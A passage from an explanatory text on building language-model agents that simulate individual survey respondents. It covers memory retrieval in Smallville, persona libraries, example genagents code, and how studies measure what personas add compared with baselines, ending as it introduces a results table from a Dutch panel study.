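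These are patterns in group averages, so they support Kang's argument about populations more than they support a claim about individuals. The agent-bank study is evidence on the other side, at least for individuals. Its current agents run on Claude Opus 5.5, an instruction-trained model, and they match their source persons far better when the prompt contains real interviews or survey answers. Someone who has only demographics and needs a realistic spread of answers therefore has more reason to try a base model than someone with rich data on real people, who would give up an assistant model's skill at using a long prompt.

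### Ready-made persona libraries

Many developers download personas instead of building them. The largest collections are not based on specific real people, so it is useful to ask what, if anything, connects them to the real world.

PersonaHub, which Tencent AI Lab introduced in 2024, derives its personas from web pages. The researchers give a model a page and ask what sort of person would be likely to read or write it, then have the model generate other people who might know that person. They describe a billion personas made this way, most only a sentence or two long. They built the library to make synthetic training data more varied, and it works for that purpose. But groups of people don't appear on web pages in proportion to their numbers, so a random sample of the personas doesn't represent any real population.

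NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, from 2025, starts from population statistics. Software draws combinations of age, sex, education, occupation and place so that the totals resemble census figures, and a language model then writes the descriptions. This gives a far better mix of people for a simulated poll, but the hobbies, ambitions and personalities are still the model's predictions about such people. Because the personas aren't based on real individuals, a researcher can't test a single persona and can only compare the whole simulated population with a real survey.

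### Memory in Smallville

An agent with a persona still needs a procedure for answering questions. This is simple if the persona is short and the agent has no new experiences. But the agents in Smallville, a town simulated in 2023, soon accumulated more experiences than would fit in a prompt.

Park and colleagues gave each agent a memory stream, a list of everything the agent had noticed or done. Each entry has a sentence of text, the time of its creation and the time of its last use. When the agent has to act or speak, the software scores all the entries and puts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

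score = recency + importance + relevance

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory is created. Tidying a room got 2, and asking someone out on a date got 8.
- Relevance measures how similar the memory is in meaning to the current situation. A model turns both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the software computes the cosine of the angle between them.

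The software rescales each component so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The formula allows a different weight for each component, but Park and colleagues set them all to 1.

Imagine that an agent based on Carol gets a call from her brother asking for money, and that it has only three memories:

| Memory | Hours since last use | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled recency + importance + relevance | Score |
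|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watered the plants | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Brother never repaid the loan | 200 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Neighbour returned the spare key | 24 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 + 0.33 + 0.29 | 1.45 |

The unpaid loan easily gets the highest score despite its age. The rescaling has the odd side effect of making a memory's score depend on what else the agent remembers. A memory left unused for the two days that the Smallville simulation lasted loses only about 21% of its original recency, but if it is the oldest one on the list, its rescaled recency is zero.

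Retrieval alone left the agents rather shallow. When someone asked Klaus, a student, which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, the version with only raw observations picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he kept passing in the corridor. To get beyond counting encounters, Park and colleagues added reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software took these steps:

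1. It gave the model the agent's 100 latest memories and asked for the three most important questions that they could answer.
2. It retrieved the memories that were relevant to each question.
3. It asked the model for five general insights, with the numbers of the memories that supported each one.
4. It stored the insights in the memory stream, where later retrievals and later reflections could use them.

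Klaus chose Maria when he had reflections about their shared devotion to research. The citations let a researcher trace a conclusion back to the events behind it, but a weak conclusion can still enter the memory stream and become the basis for the next one. Park and colleagues found that the most common errors in Smallville included missed memories and embellished ones.

Planning was meant to keep agents from repeating activities. Without a plan, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch was a sensible answer each time it was prompted for his next action. With planning, the model first wrote a plan for the day in five to eight parts, then divided it into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan was also stored in the memory stream. At every time step, the model used the agent's new observations to determine whether the agent should continue with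 the plan or react. If the agent reacted, the model rewrote the rest of the plan.

### The whole interview in one prompt

An agent that answers a questionnaire doesn't have to simulate daily activities such as eating lunch, and its past is fixed. By 2024, a language model could also take in a complete interview at once. For the agent bank, Park and colleagues therefore stopped searching for a few relevant memories and put the whole transcript into the prompt. The participant's side of the transcript averages about 6,500 words, and the AI interviewer's side adds about 5,400.

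The study kept a form of reflection. In its original version, GPT-4o read each transcript four times, as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and wrote up to 20 observations each time. For each question, the model chose the expert best placed to answer it. The software added that expert's notes to the transcript, and the model then reasoned step by step about what kind of person would choose each option before predicting the participant's choice.

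In Carol's case, the political scientist might note that she distrusts national politicians but wants the state to be tougher on crime, and the psychologist might note that she relies on people who have proved themselves. These notes bring together remarks from different parts of a long conversation, which GPT-4o might otherwise have missed, but they add no new data about her. They can also be wrong, and a wrong summary from a supposed expert may influence GPT-4o's answers more than the remark it came from.

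The current version of the study doesn't use expert notes. Claude Opus 5.5 gets the participant's material in labelled blocks, an instruction to answer "exactly as this person would", and up to four questions with their answer options. It must reply in a fixed format, either repeating one of the options word for word or giving a number within the allowed range. In a trial with 64 participants, changing the prompt or the amount of reasoning made no difference to accuracy. Because the study changed the model as well as the procedure, we can't tell whether expert notes ever helped GPT-4o. Still, someone starting today should probably try the plain prompt first.

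Asking four questions at a time saves a lot of computing, because the software sends each transcript about 45 times instead of 177 to cover the 177 General Social Survey questions. For survey-based agents, the persona must leave out the answers to all four questions in the block. If the builder removes only one answer at a time, the model can copy the other three.

Some tasks do need a little memory. In the experiments, participants saw a scenario and then made several decisions about it, so the researchers added the scenario and the agent's earlier choices to the end of the prompt in ordinary language. The AI interviewer needed more memory. Park and colleagues thought an ever-longer prompt might lead to worse follow-up questions, so they gave the interviewer's model short notes on what the participant had said so far, plus the last 5,000 characters of the conversation. This approach is quite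 close to the Smallville design and would also suit agents that live through many events or talk to one another for a long time.

### Asking questions with the public code

The *genagents* code from Stanford University combines both approaches by giving each agent a set of fixed attributes, called a scratchpad, and a memory stream. The following Python program creates an agent for Carol and asks it three kinds of question.

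```python
from genagents.genagents import GenerativeAgent

carol = GenerativeAgent()
carol.update_scratch({
    "first_name": "Carol",
    "age": 52,
    "gender": "female",
    "race": "white",
    "political_views": "moderate"
})
carol.remember("Stopped lending money to her brother years ago.", time_step=1)
carol.remember("The neighbours have a key to her home.", time_step=1)

# Categorical: the agent picks one of the options
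trust = carol.categorical_resp({
    "Can most people be trusted?":
        ["Most people can be trusted", "You can't be too careful"]
})
print(trust["responses"])

# Numerical: the agent gives a number within the range
safety = carol.numerical_resp({
    "From 0 to 10, how safe do you feel at home?": [0, 10]
}, float_resp=False)
print(safety["responses"])

# Open: the agent replies in its own words
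reply = carol.utterance([
    ("Interviewer", "Why did you stop lending money to your brother?")
])
print(reply)
```

The setting `float_resp=False` specifies that the answer should be a whole number. The command `carol.reflect(anchor="family", time_step=2)` has the model write reflections on a topic and store them as memories. Like the model-written biography, these reflections may add things that Carol never said, so it is better to leave them out of a first test. The `save` command stores the agent in a folder so that it can be asked new questions in a later session.

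The three kinds of answer differ in how easy they are to check. The categorical answer either matches Carol's real answer or doesn't. The researcher can measure how far off the numerical answer is, so a 7 counts as nearly right if she said 8. The open answer is the hardest to check. Nothing in Carol's ten answers explains why she stopped lending money to her brother, but the agent will almost certainly give a reason.

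Running the code requires an OpenAI account. The example settings use GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that is enough for learning how the agents work. The published accuracy figures come from other models, so a builder has to measure accuracy again.

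## How much a persona adds

An agent can match most of Carol's answers without using her persona. Language models can already predict a good deal about how people answer surveys, and on many questions most people give the same answer. To measure what the persona adds, a researcher has to ask the same held-out questions under other conditions and compare the scores.

### The comparisons worth running

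In an invented example, survey-based agents of 500 people match 68% of those people's answers to held-out questions, and the people themselves repeat 80% of their answers two weeks later. The agents' normalized accuracy, which is their accuracy divided by the people's own consistency, is therefore 85% (68/80). That looks much less impressive alongside the example's other scores than it does alone.

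| Comparison | What predicts Carol's answer | Score | What the agents rule out by doing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | The same model, given only the question | 61% | The model's default answers explain the score |
| Shuffled persona | The same model, given another respondent's persona | 62% | Any realistic persona in that format would do |
| Most common answer | The option that most other respondents chose | 64% | Knowing what people in general think is enough |
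| Demographics only | The same model, given a few facts about Carol | 66% | Differences between groups explain the score |
| Trained statistical model | Ordinary statistics, fitted to other people's answers | 71% | A simpler method gets as much from the same data |

The hundreds of survey answers in each persona raised the score by two points over a few facts alone. The statistical model scored 71%, so the answers contained useful information that the agents missed.

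Shuffling personas takes almost no extra work, because the builder already has them all. Giving Carol's agent Dan's persona keeps the length and format of the prompt roughly the same. If the agents score as well with the wrong personas, any improvement over no persona came from something general, such as a cue to answer like a survey respondent instead of a helpful assistant. Moon and colleagues ran a version of this test when they matched backstories to respondents at random. A stricter version swaps personas only between people with the same demographics, so any drop in accuracy must come from the individual details.

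Always guessing the most common answer is harder to beat than it looks, because an agent that tries to identify people in the minority can easily match fewer respondents. Researchers should calculate the most common answer from people outside the test. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses baselines of this type, which start from the average answer to each item.

A trained statistical model has an unfair advantage over the agents because it learns from other people's real answers to the held-out question. It can't be trained to predict opinions of a product that doesn't exist yet, because there are no answers to learn from. When such a model can be trained, its score gives a rough idea of how much the persona data can predict. If the model also does badly, a better prompt probably won't help the agents.

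### Measuring what there is to predict

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) examined ten datasets in which people had rated short texts for qualities such as politeness or toxicity, along with the 2012 presidential votes of 2,728 Americans. They first used regression to measure how much of the variation in people's answers the persona variables could explain. These variables were mostly demographics, plus attitudes and habits where the dataset included them.

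The persona variables explained at most 10.6% of the variation in the ratings, and only 1.4% for politeness. They explained 72% of the variation in votes, but this is close to the best case for a persona, because the voting data included attitudes and behaviour and American voters have become very predictable. The regression assumed linear effects, so a more flexible method might explain somewhat more of the variation in the ratings. Even then, a model probably couldn't predict how a particular person would rate an email's politeness from their age and gender.

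Hu and Collier then had six large models predict 600 ratings from each of four datasets, with and without a persona. On one set of tweets, GPT-4's predictions explained 56% of the variation in toxicity ratings without personas and 53% with them. For Llama-2-70b, the figure rose from 17% to 40%. But the persona variables themselves explained about 3% of the variation in the sample, so most of Llama's improvement must have had another cause. The longer prompt probably made a weak model better at rating tweets in general, and a test with shuffled personas could have confirmed this.

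The models made better use of persona variables on survey questions where those variables were more closely related to people's answers. Without training on the real answers, the best 70-billion-parameter model captured 81% of the variation that a regression trained on them could explain. A builder with a few hundred real answers can therefore run a regression first to roughly judge whether the simulation is worth paying for.

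### Two thousand digital twins

Many researchers call an agent built from a real person's data a digital twin. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues paid 2,058 Americans $37 each to answer 500 questions, which took almost two and a half hours spread over several weeks. The questions include 279 on personality, 85 that test cognitive ability and 34 on economic preferences such as patience and attitude to risk. The answers are public, unlike the Stanford interviews.

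The researchers held out 88 questions from classic experiments on biases in judgement and a set of purchase decisions. Participants answered these again two weeks after the third round. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.7%, with partial credit for near misses on numerical scales. The participants' consistency was 81.7%, so the agents' normalized accuracy was 88%.

However, random guessing scored 59.2% on the same questions, which is a normalized accuracy of 72%. The agents still did well, but if we measure from the random score instead of from zero, they covered 56% of the distance to the participants' own consistency, rather than 88%.

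Toubia and colleagues also tried about a dozen ways of building and running the agents, and the scores all fell between 67.9% and 71.9%. Replacing the full answers with a summary lowered the score by almost four points. Neither asking the model to reason first nor upgrading to the full GPT-4.1 made a real difference.

The first tests had no demographics-only or no-persona condition, so they couldn't show how much the 400 or so answers in each persona contributed. A larger team at Columbia University tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies on topics such as privacy, luxury goods, hiring algorithms and misinformation, and compared 1,784 participants' answers with their agents' answers on 164 outcomes.

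| Persona | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their agent's, as a share of the scale's range. If Carol answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her agent answers 6, the agent scores 0.833. This measure is very forgiving. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, an agent that always picked the midpoint would score 0.75, slightly above the average for agents with full personas.

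The correlation is more informative because it measures, for each outcome, whether people who gave higher answers also had agents that gave higher answers. Agents that always give the average answer get no credit for it, and shuffling the personas would reduce the correlation to about zero. The full personas scored about a third higher than demographics on this measure. But a correlation of 0.2 means the agents' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

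Park and colleagues report much higher correlations for the 1,052-person study, but they calculated them differently, comparing each person with their agent across many questions. An agent can score well on that measure just by agreeing with the statements that nearly everyone agrees with. Someone comparing two studies should check whether the researchers calculated correlations across questions for each person or across people for each question.

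### Seven facts against 175 answers

Extra survey answers helped much more in a study of older Europeans. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) used the SHARE survey to build two agents for each of 5,461 people in France, Germany and Spain. The team included Bernstein and Kamphorst from the agent-bank study.

The researchers gave one agent seven facts about the person: country, age, gender, employment status, income, education and marital status. They gave the other the same facts plus the person's answers to the rest of the survey, about 175 in all. SHARE's terms of access ruled out commercial cloud models, so they ran a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, on their own computers. As a baseline, they trained a separate random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many small decision trees) for each question.

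The table shows seven of the 15 questions. For numerical answers, the score is the correlation between predicted and real answers. For the others, it is weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both false alarms and missed cases for each answer option.

| Question | Score | Demographics only | Survey-based | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of living to a given age | Correlation | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
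| Chances of working full-time after 63 | Correlation | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction with life | Correlation | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| General health | F1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Needing help with medical instructions | F1 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Willingness to take financial risks | F1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Sum on compound interest | F1 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

The survey-based agents beat the demographics-only agents on 14 of the 15 questions and tied on the other. The random forests beat the survey-based agents on 11 questions, but the agents did better on the other four, even though the language model had not seen anyone else's answers to those questions. An insurer that already has thousands of real answers to a question and wants to predict more would usually do better with the random forest.

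Better information about a person doesn't reliably stop the model from using knowledge the person lacks. The compound-interest question asks how much €2,000 becomes after two years at 10%. Nearly all the demographics-only agents correctly answered €2,420, while many real respondents got it wrong or said they didn't know. When agents had the full survey answers, more of them made believable mistakes, such as leaving out the interest on the interest, but they were still much too good at arithmetic.

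The extra answers helped a lot here and little in the Columbia studies, partly because the studies gave their personas different demographic facts. Peng and colleagues included party, ideology, religion and religious attendance among their 14 facts, and a persona with those is hard to improve on. The seven facts in the SHARE study included none of them.

How closely the persona's contents relate to the questions probably matters more. Garzón and colleagues removed only the target question from each persona, so an agent predicting a person's general health could still see how often that person felt full of energy. The Columbia participants answered questions from new studies, some with previously unused materials. The 1,052-person study also fits this explanation. Its demographics-only agents knew people's ideology but still trailed the interview-based agents by nine points on survey questions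 that often overlapped with the interview.

A builder should therefore test agents on questions about as loosely related to the persona as those in the intended study. If a persona is built from a long health questionnaire, testing the agent on one held-out item will overestimate how accurately it answers questions about holiday plans.

Garzón and colleagues ran one of these harder tests. They built agents from the 2004 General Social Survey and gave them a questionnaire from an older study of 270 working Americans, which had found that financial knowledge, willingness to take risks and thinking about the future affect retirement saving in combination. Only the survey-based agents produced statistically significant combined effects. But this was not a successful replication, because the combined effect of risk-taking and future thinking went in the opposite direction from the original, and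 the agents showed another effect that the original study hadn't found.

Companies may be more interested in whether they can use data they already have. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built twins from the Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey of German households, and reports accuracy and correlations of the same order of magnitude as those of twins built from purpose-made interviews and surveys. For accuracy, this is a loose comparison, because any two figures above 50% are within a factor of two of each other. The best version put all of a person's answers into the prompt as a dialogue and let the model reason before replying. A cheaper version that used 75% of the answers and no reasoning performed almost as well.

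The paper concludes that any firm with a varied panel of customer responses can now build twins. But the German panel covers the general population, and the paper acknowledges that its questions are not comparable with choices between brands. A supermarket would have to test whether its loyalty-card records work just as well.

### When more detail made no difference, or did harm

Two studies from 2026 are much less encouraging about personas. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) used 31 questions and about 2,600 American respondents from the World Values Survey. They gave two small open models each respondent's gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity, and compared the answers with those the same models gave without a persona.

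| | Random guessing | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 27.3% | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.3% | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Neither difference between persona and no persona was statistically significant. The persona hardly changed the results on most questions but changed them a lot on a few. On the question about confidence in the United Nations, it increased exact matches with both models.

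The overall result has at least two possible explanations. The models may be bad at using a description, since Llama-2-13B dates from 2023 and Qwen3-4B is small enough to run on a laptop. Alternatively, the eight attributes, which leave out politics, may predict very little about answers to these 31 questions. The regression that Hu and Collier recommend would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone runs it, the study is a good reason to include a no-persona condition, but only weak evidence against using personas with a better model and richer data.

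Adding detail can make agents' predictions less accurate, according to the other study, *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026). In it, groups of agents predicted whether companies' social media posts and marketing emails would get high or low engagement. Agents with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time on average. Agents with detailed customer profiles were right 52.7% of the time when the profiles were generated automatically and 50.7% when experts had defined them for the brand.

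The profiles in this comparison describe types of customer and did not come from real people's answers. For the main tests, GPT-5.2 wrote them using web searches, and the researchers checked that they were plausible. The researchers also averaged the responses of many agents to predict how a whole audience would react, so no agent had to match a particular person. The study is good evidence against inventing elaborate customer profiles, but it has little bearing on agents built from interviews or questionnaires.

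Bhattacharyya and colleagues also compared models' internal numerical representations of different personas. When they added education, decision style and background to age and gender, these representations became more alike. The average distance between them shrank by 59% in one large Qwen model. Lengthening a persona without adding attributes had no consistent effect, so prompt length wasn't the main cause.

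Real answers seem to have the opposite effect, at least on what agents say. When Garzón and colleagues asked their American agents the questions about thinking ahead, the survey-based agents gave 90 distinct sets of answers per 100 agents, compared with 57 for the demographics-only agents. The two studies measured different things, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that invented backgrounds tend to be typical, whereas Carol's actual answers include some that are unusual for a woman of her age.

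### Values, traits and reasons

Values and personality traits should predict people's choices better than demographics do, and some evidence supports this. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), one model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them, and another model uses the description to predict the person's other ratings. The descriptions contained more useful information than demographics and kept at least 70% of the useful information in the ratings they were based on.

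Value profiles of this kind have an advantage over a questionnaire about values in general, because they come from the same sort of judgement they have to predict. A description of Carol's values based on how she rated ten chatbot replies will help predict her rating of the eleventh. The Columbia agents had the much harder task of predicting responses on new topics from 279 answers about personality, covering traits from extraversion to the need to be unique, as well as the tests and economic questions. All of this raised the correlation on new topics from 0.145 to 0.197 but did not change accuracy.

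In a method called PB&J (Psychology of Behavior and Judgments), a model writes a rationale for each of a person's previous answers, guided by a psychological theory such as the Big Five, Schwartz's values or "primal world beliefs", which are very general beliefs about the world, such as whether it is safe or interesting. The answers and rationales together form the persona. If Carol had said that she wanted longer prison sentences, the rationale might be that she sees the world as dangerous.

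*Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* (2025) reports that these rationales improve predictions, and compares them with people's own explanations in a pilot study. The researchers asked 100 people 30 opinion-poll questions from OpinionQA and had them explain their first nine answers. GPT-4 then predicted the other 21. Personas with the people's own explanations predicted answers better than every other type except the one with rationales about primal world beliefs, where the difference was not statistically significant.

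With only 100 people, that last result doesn't mean the two are equally good. Like the expert notes in the agent-bank study, the generated rationales add no new facts about anyone, and they can be wrong. Asking people why they gave nine of their answers takes a few minutes and avoids the problem, so it is probably the better option for anyone who can still contact their respondents.

Some studies show only that a model can follow the scores in its prompt. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) used software to score the speeches, interviews and news coverage of 25 drug-company chief executives on five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They then built four agents of each executive and gave each agent a standard questionnaire about the same concerns.

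Agents with the scores and demographics gave answers that correlated with the scores at 0.60 to 0.67 for every concern except authority, where the correlation was 0.18. Agents with only demographics, or only the executives' own words, gave answers with little consistent relationship to the scores. Oddly, adding the original texts to the scores made the match worse. The comparison is a useful check that the information in the prompt affects the agents' answers, but the executives never filled in the questionnaire. An agent that is given a high fairness score and then rates fairness as important has repeated its prompt, and may still be a poor guide to what the executive would do.

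So far, information about people's values and traits predicts their choices better than demographics do when those choices are similar to the data the information came from. There is little evidence that a general personality profile predicts what someone will do in a new situation.

### From stated views to actions

Most of the tests above compare one questionnaire with another. Behavior is harder to predict, partly because it often conflicts with what people say. Privacy researchers call one example of this the privacy paradox, in which people who say they worry about their data hand it over anyway.

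In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) collected the answers of 1,000 people from five published studies about chatbots and other AI systems. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 9,400 decisions and judgements about sharing data. The personas contained up to three kinds of information: demographics, experience with AI, and general attitudes to privacy. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched the person's exactly on a four- or five-point scale, or came within 15 points of it on a scale from 0 to 100.

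Gemini 3.1 Pro got the best result, 40.4%, when given people's experience and attitudes, compared with 36.3% without a persona. Demographics alone helped least, whereas in the Columbia studies they accounted for nearly all the improvement. The demographic data also differed, with some of the privacy studies recording little more than age and country. Earlier research had already found that demographics don't explain people's privacy settings.

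Attitudes alone were less useful on average than experience with AI alone, even though they were the most obviously relevant information. The persona helped most for people who were very concerned about privacy and had moderate experience, raising accuracy by 8.5 points. For unconcerned people with a lot of experience, it added only one point. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that models treat heavy use of AI as a sign that someone will share almost anything. Larger models, more reasoning and instructions based on psychological theories of privacy made almost no difference.

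Guessing the most common answer to each question scored 48.8% and beat Gemini in all five studies. The comparison somewhat favors guessing, because the most common answer comes from real responses to the same questions, including those of the people being tested, while Gemini had no responses. But a practitioner who could survey a few dozen people would learn more about a typical user's answer from them than from Gemini with a persona.

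The scoring rule also affects how useful the personas look. When answers one step off on a five-point scale counted as correct, Gemini scored 62.7% with a persona and 62.3% without. At the next level of tolerance, it did slightly better without one. The persona seems to have helped the model choose the exact option more often without bringing its answers closer in general.

Much of what *PrivacySim* calls behaviour is self-report. In one of the studies, participants reported how often they share their name or phone number with a chatbot, and nobody checked the chat logs. In another, they judged whether a use of their data was appropriate. Predictions of observed behaviour could well be less accurate.

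The experiments in *Twin-2K-500* come a little closer to behaviour, because participants had to make a choice instead of describing themselves. The agents failed in several of them by choosing the option that looks best on paper more often than participants did. In one task, always betting on the more likely outcome gives the most correct guesses on average. About 30% of participants did so, and so did every agent. In another, participants decided whether to take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a 10% risk from the disease. About 45% refused it, compared with 4% of the agents. The agents made these choices even though their personas included people's scores on tests of reasoning and numeracy.

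An agent's actions can also conflict with its own answers. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) tested for this without human data in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* They first asked agents what they thought about nine topics, from immigration to Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, and how easily other people could persuade them. They then paired the agents for a conversation, and another model rated their agreement from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

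As expected, agents with similar opinions agreed more, and so did agents that had described themselves as open to persuasion. But agreement between agents with opposite opinions still averaged about 3.6, and fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. Two agents that both strongly disliked something agreed less than two that both liked it. Among pairs with opposite opinions, greater openness did not reliably lead to more agreement. In formal tests of seven small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters), all seven passed the two simple tests, but none passed the tests for suppressed disagreement or shared dislikes.

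Mooney and colleagues assume that opposite opinions should produce as much disagreement as identical opinions produce agreement, which would put the average at 1.8. That seems too strict, because two strangers who disagree about taxes are often polite about it, and the study has no human conversations to compare with. Its models are also small and now old. The difference between shared likes and shared dislikes is harder to justify. The study does show that an agent may answer a questionnaire correctly and still not act on its answer, so anyone who wants agents to negotiate, shop or argue has to test them doing that.

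One way to improve predictions of behaviour is to describe behaviour in the persona. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) simulate people using an AI assistant. They argue that age or occupation gives only indirect clues to how someone will act in a chat, so the model fills in the rest with stereotypes. Their personas instead describe what the user wants and, separately, how the user behaves: how they phrase requests, how much they specify, and how they react to a bad reply.

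To improve a description, the researchers have a simulated user act it out, compare the result with the real conversation, and revise the description to correct the differences. A model rated the resemblance between simulated and real users on a scale from 1 to 10, and its ratings rose from 3.4 to 4.9 after one round and to 6.1 after ten. The researchers also trained a small model to write descriptions in a single pass, and these led to more faithful simulations than those written by GPT-5.5.

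The description comes from the same conversation that the agent then has to reproduce, so the main scores are far from a held-out test. But the trained model's descriptions also improved simulations of tasks that weren't in that conversation. A company that wants to know how a particular customer will interact with its chatbot may learn more from a few of that customer's old chats than from a questionnaire about their values.

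## Testing a whole population of agents

A pollster cares about the public as a whole rather than any one person. A simulated population can match the public's overall figures exactly and still be badly wrong about how much opinions vary, how groups differ and which opinions go together.

In this invented example, six people and their agents rate two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

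| | Courts are too lenient: person | Courts are too lenient: agent | Taxes are too high: person | Taxes are too high: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Dan | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ed | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fay | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Gus | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The agents' average on each statement matches the people's exactly, but only one of the 12 individual answers does (Gus on taxes). The agents never choose 1 or 5, so their answers about the courts vary only half as much as people's. The three men average 3.3 on the courts and the three women 2.7, but the agents for each group average 3.0. The people's two opinions are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08, but each agent gives both statements the same rating, so the agents' correlation is 1. Anyone studying these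 agents would conclude that people who want tougher courts also want lower taxes.

### What to check

Each of these errors needs its own check, and a simulated experiment also needs a check on the size of the effect. Park and colleagues ran all of these checks on their 1,052 participants. The table shows some of their results with Claude Opus 5.5.

| Check | Measure | People | Demographics-only agents | Agents with interviews and survey answers |
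|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | Typical distance from people's average, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Spread | Standard deviation relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Political groups | Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Relations between answers | Average correlation between two questions | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Experiments | Median size of effect relative to people's | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

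The correlations are absolute values, so they measure only strength. Richer personas closed roughly half of each gap. But even the better agents were much too predictable from their politics. A researcher who used them to study which attitudes go together would find links nearly twice as strong as the real ones.

Some loss of spread is unavoidable when agents always give the likeliest answer. Park and colleagues also trained an ordinary statistical model on other participants' answers, and its predictions had 0.85 times the spread of people's answers, about the same as the agents with the richest personas. The correlations between its answers to different questions were 1.45 times as strong as people's, compared with 1.74 times for those agents. So part of the exaggeration in the correlations comes from predicting the likeliest answer, and the language model adds the rest.

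The problem also varies between models. With GPT-4o, the same team's demographics-only agents had 0.94 of people's spread, and richer personas did not improve on that. A builder who switches to a newer model should therefore repeat these checks, even if the new model matches more individual answers.

### How close is close enough

The earliest tests of simulated respondents relied partly on human judges. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that Argyle and colleagues, in their work on silicon sampling, had people try to tell texts by humans from texts by GPT-3. Like the believability rankings in Smallville, this tests only how convincing the texts are.

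Park and colleagues cite *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) for three statistical problems with synthetic survey data: averages that are too high or too low, too little variation, and answers that correlate too strongly with one another.

Even two real polls differ by chance, so a simulated population should not be expected to match a poll perfectly. For an answer that half the public gives, a random poll of 1,000 people will be off by about 1.3 points on average. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) uses this chance error as its benchmark. Morris, Leff and Enns published the study with Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in simulated ones failing. But the report includes the full question wording and an example prompt.

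Morris and colleagues drew 1,000 adults from census records. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 of Verasight's interviews then assigned each adult a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their finances and a main news source. GPT-5.4 gave the probability of each answer for each agent.

Across 16 political questions, the simulated percentages were off by 6.6 points on average. The error was 2.1 points for approval of President Trump and 1.8 for voting intentions in the congressional elections, close to a real poll's error. It was 12.8 points for how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela, which happened after the model's training. Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

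The results by party were much worse, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Both groups came out too close to an even split, so their errors partly cancelled in the national figures. The 1,052-person study had the opposite problem, with politics determining too much. The splits may have been too even here because Morris and colleagues predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate models, which could have produced agents with unusual combinations of the three. They estimate that the assigned attitudes account for 3.6 of the 6.6 points of error and GPT-5.4 for the other 3.0. The study is therefore a fair test of agents built from census records, but weaker evidence about agents that have a real person's answers.

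An old survey is another useful benchmark. For 132 questions, Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the public results of the 2022 General Social Survey. On average, about 7% of the answers would have to change to make the two sets of percentages match. Compared with the participants' original answers, the figure was 11% for agents with interviews and survey answers, 24% for demographics-only agents, and 2% for the participants' own answers two weeks later. If someone has asked the public the same question in the last few years, the published result is probably a better estimate than a simulation.

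### Better percentages without better individuals

Personas usually improve the simulated percentages more than the match with individuals. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured both in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, using the LISS panel, a long-running survey of Dutch households. They built personas from people's backgrounds and their answers before 2023, then tested the agents on later answers. The table shows GPT-5.4's results for 500 people on the panel's regular questionnaires.

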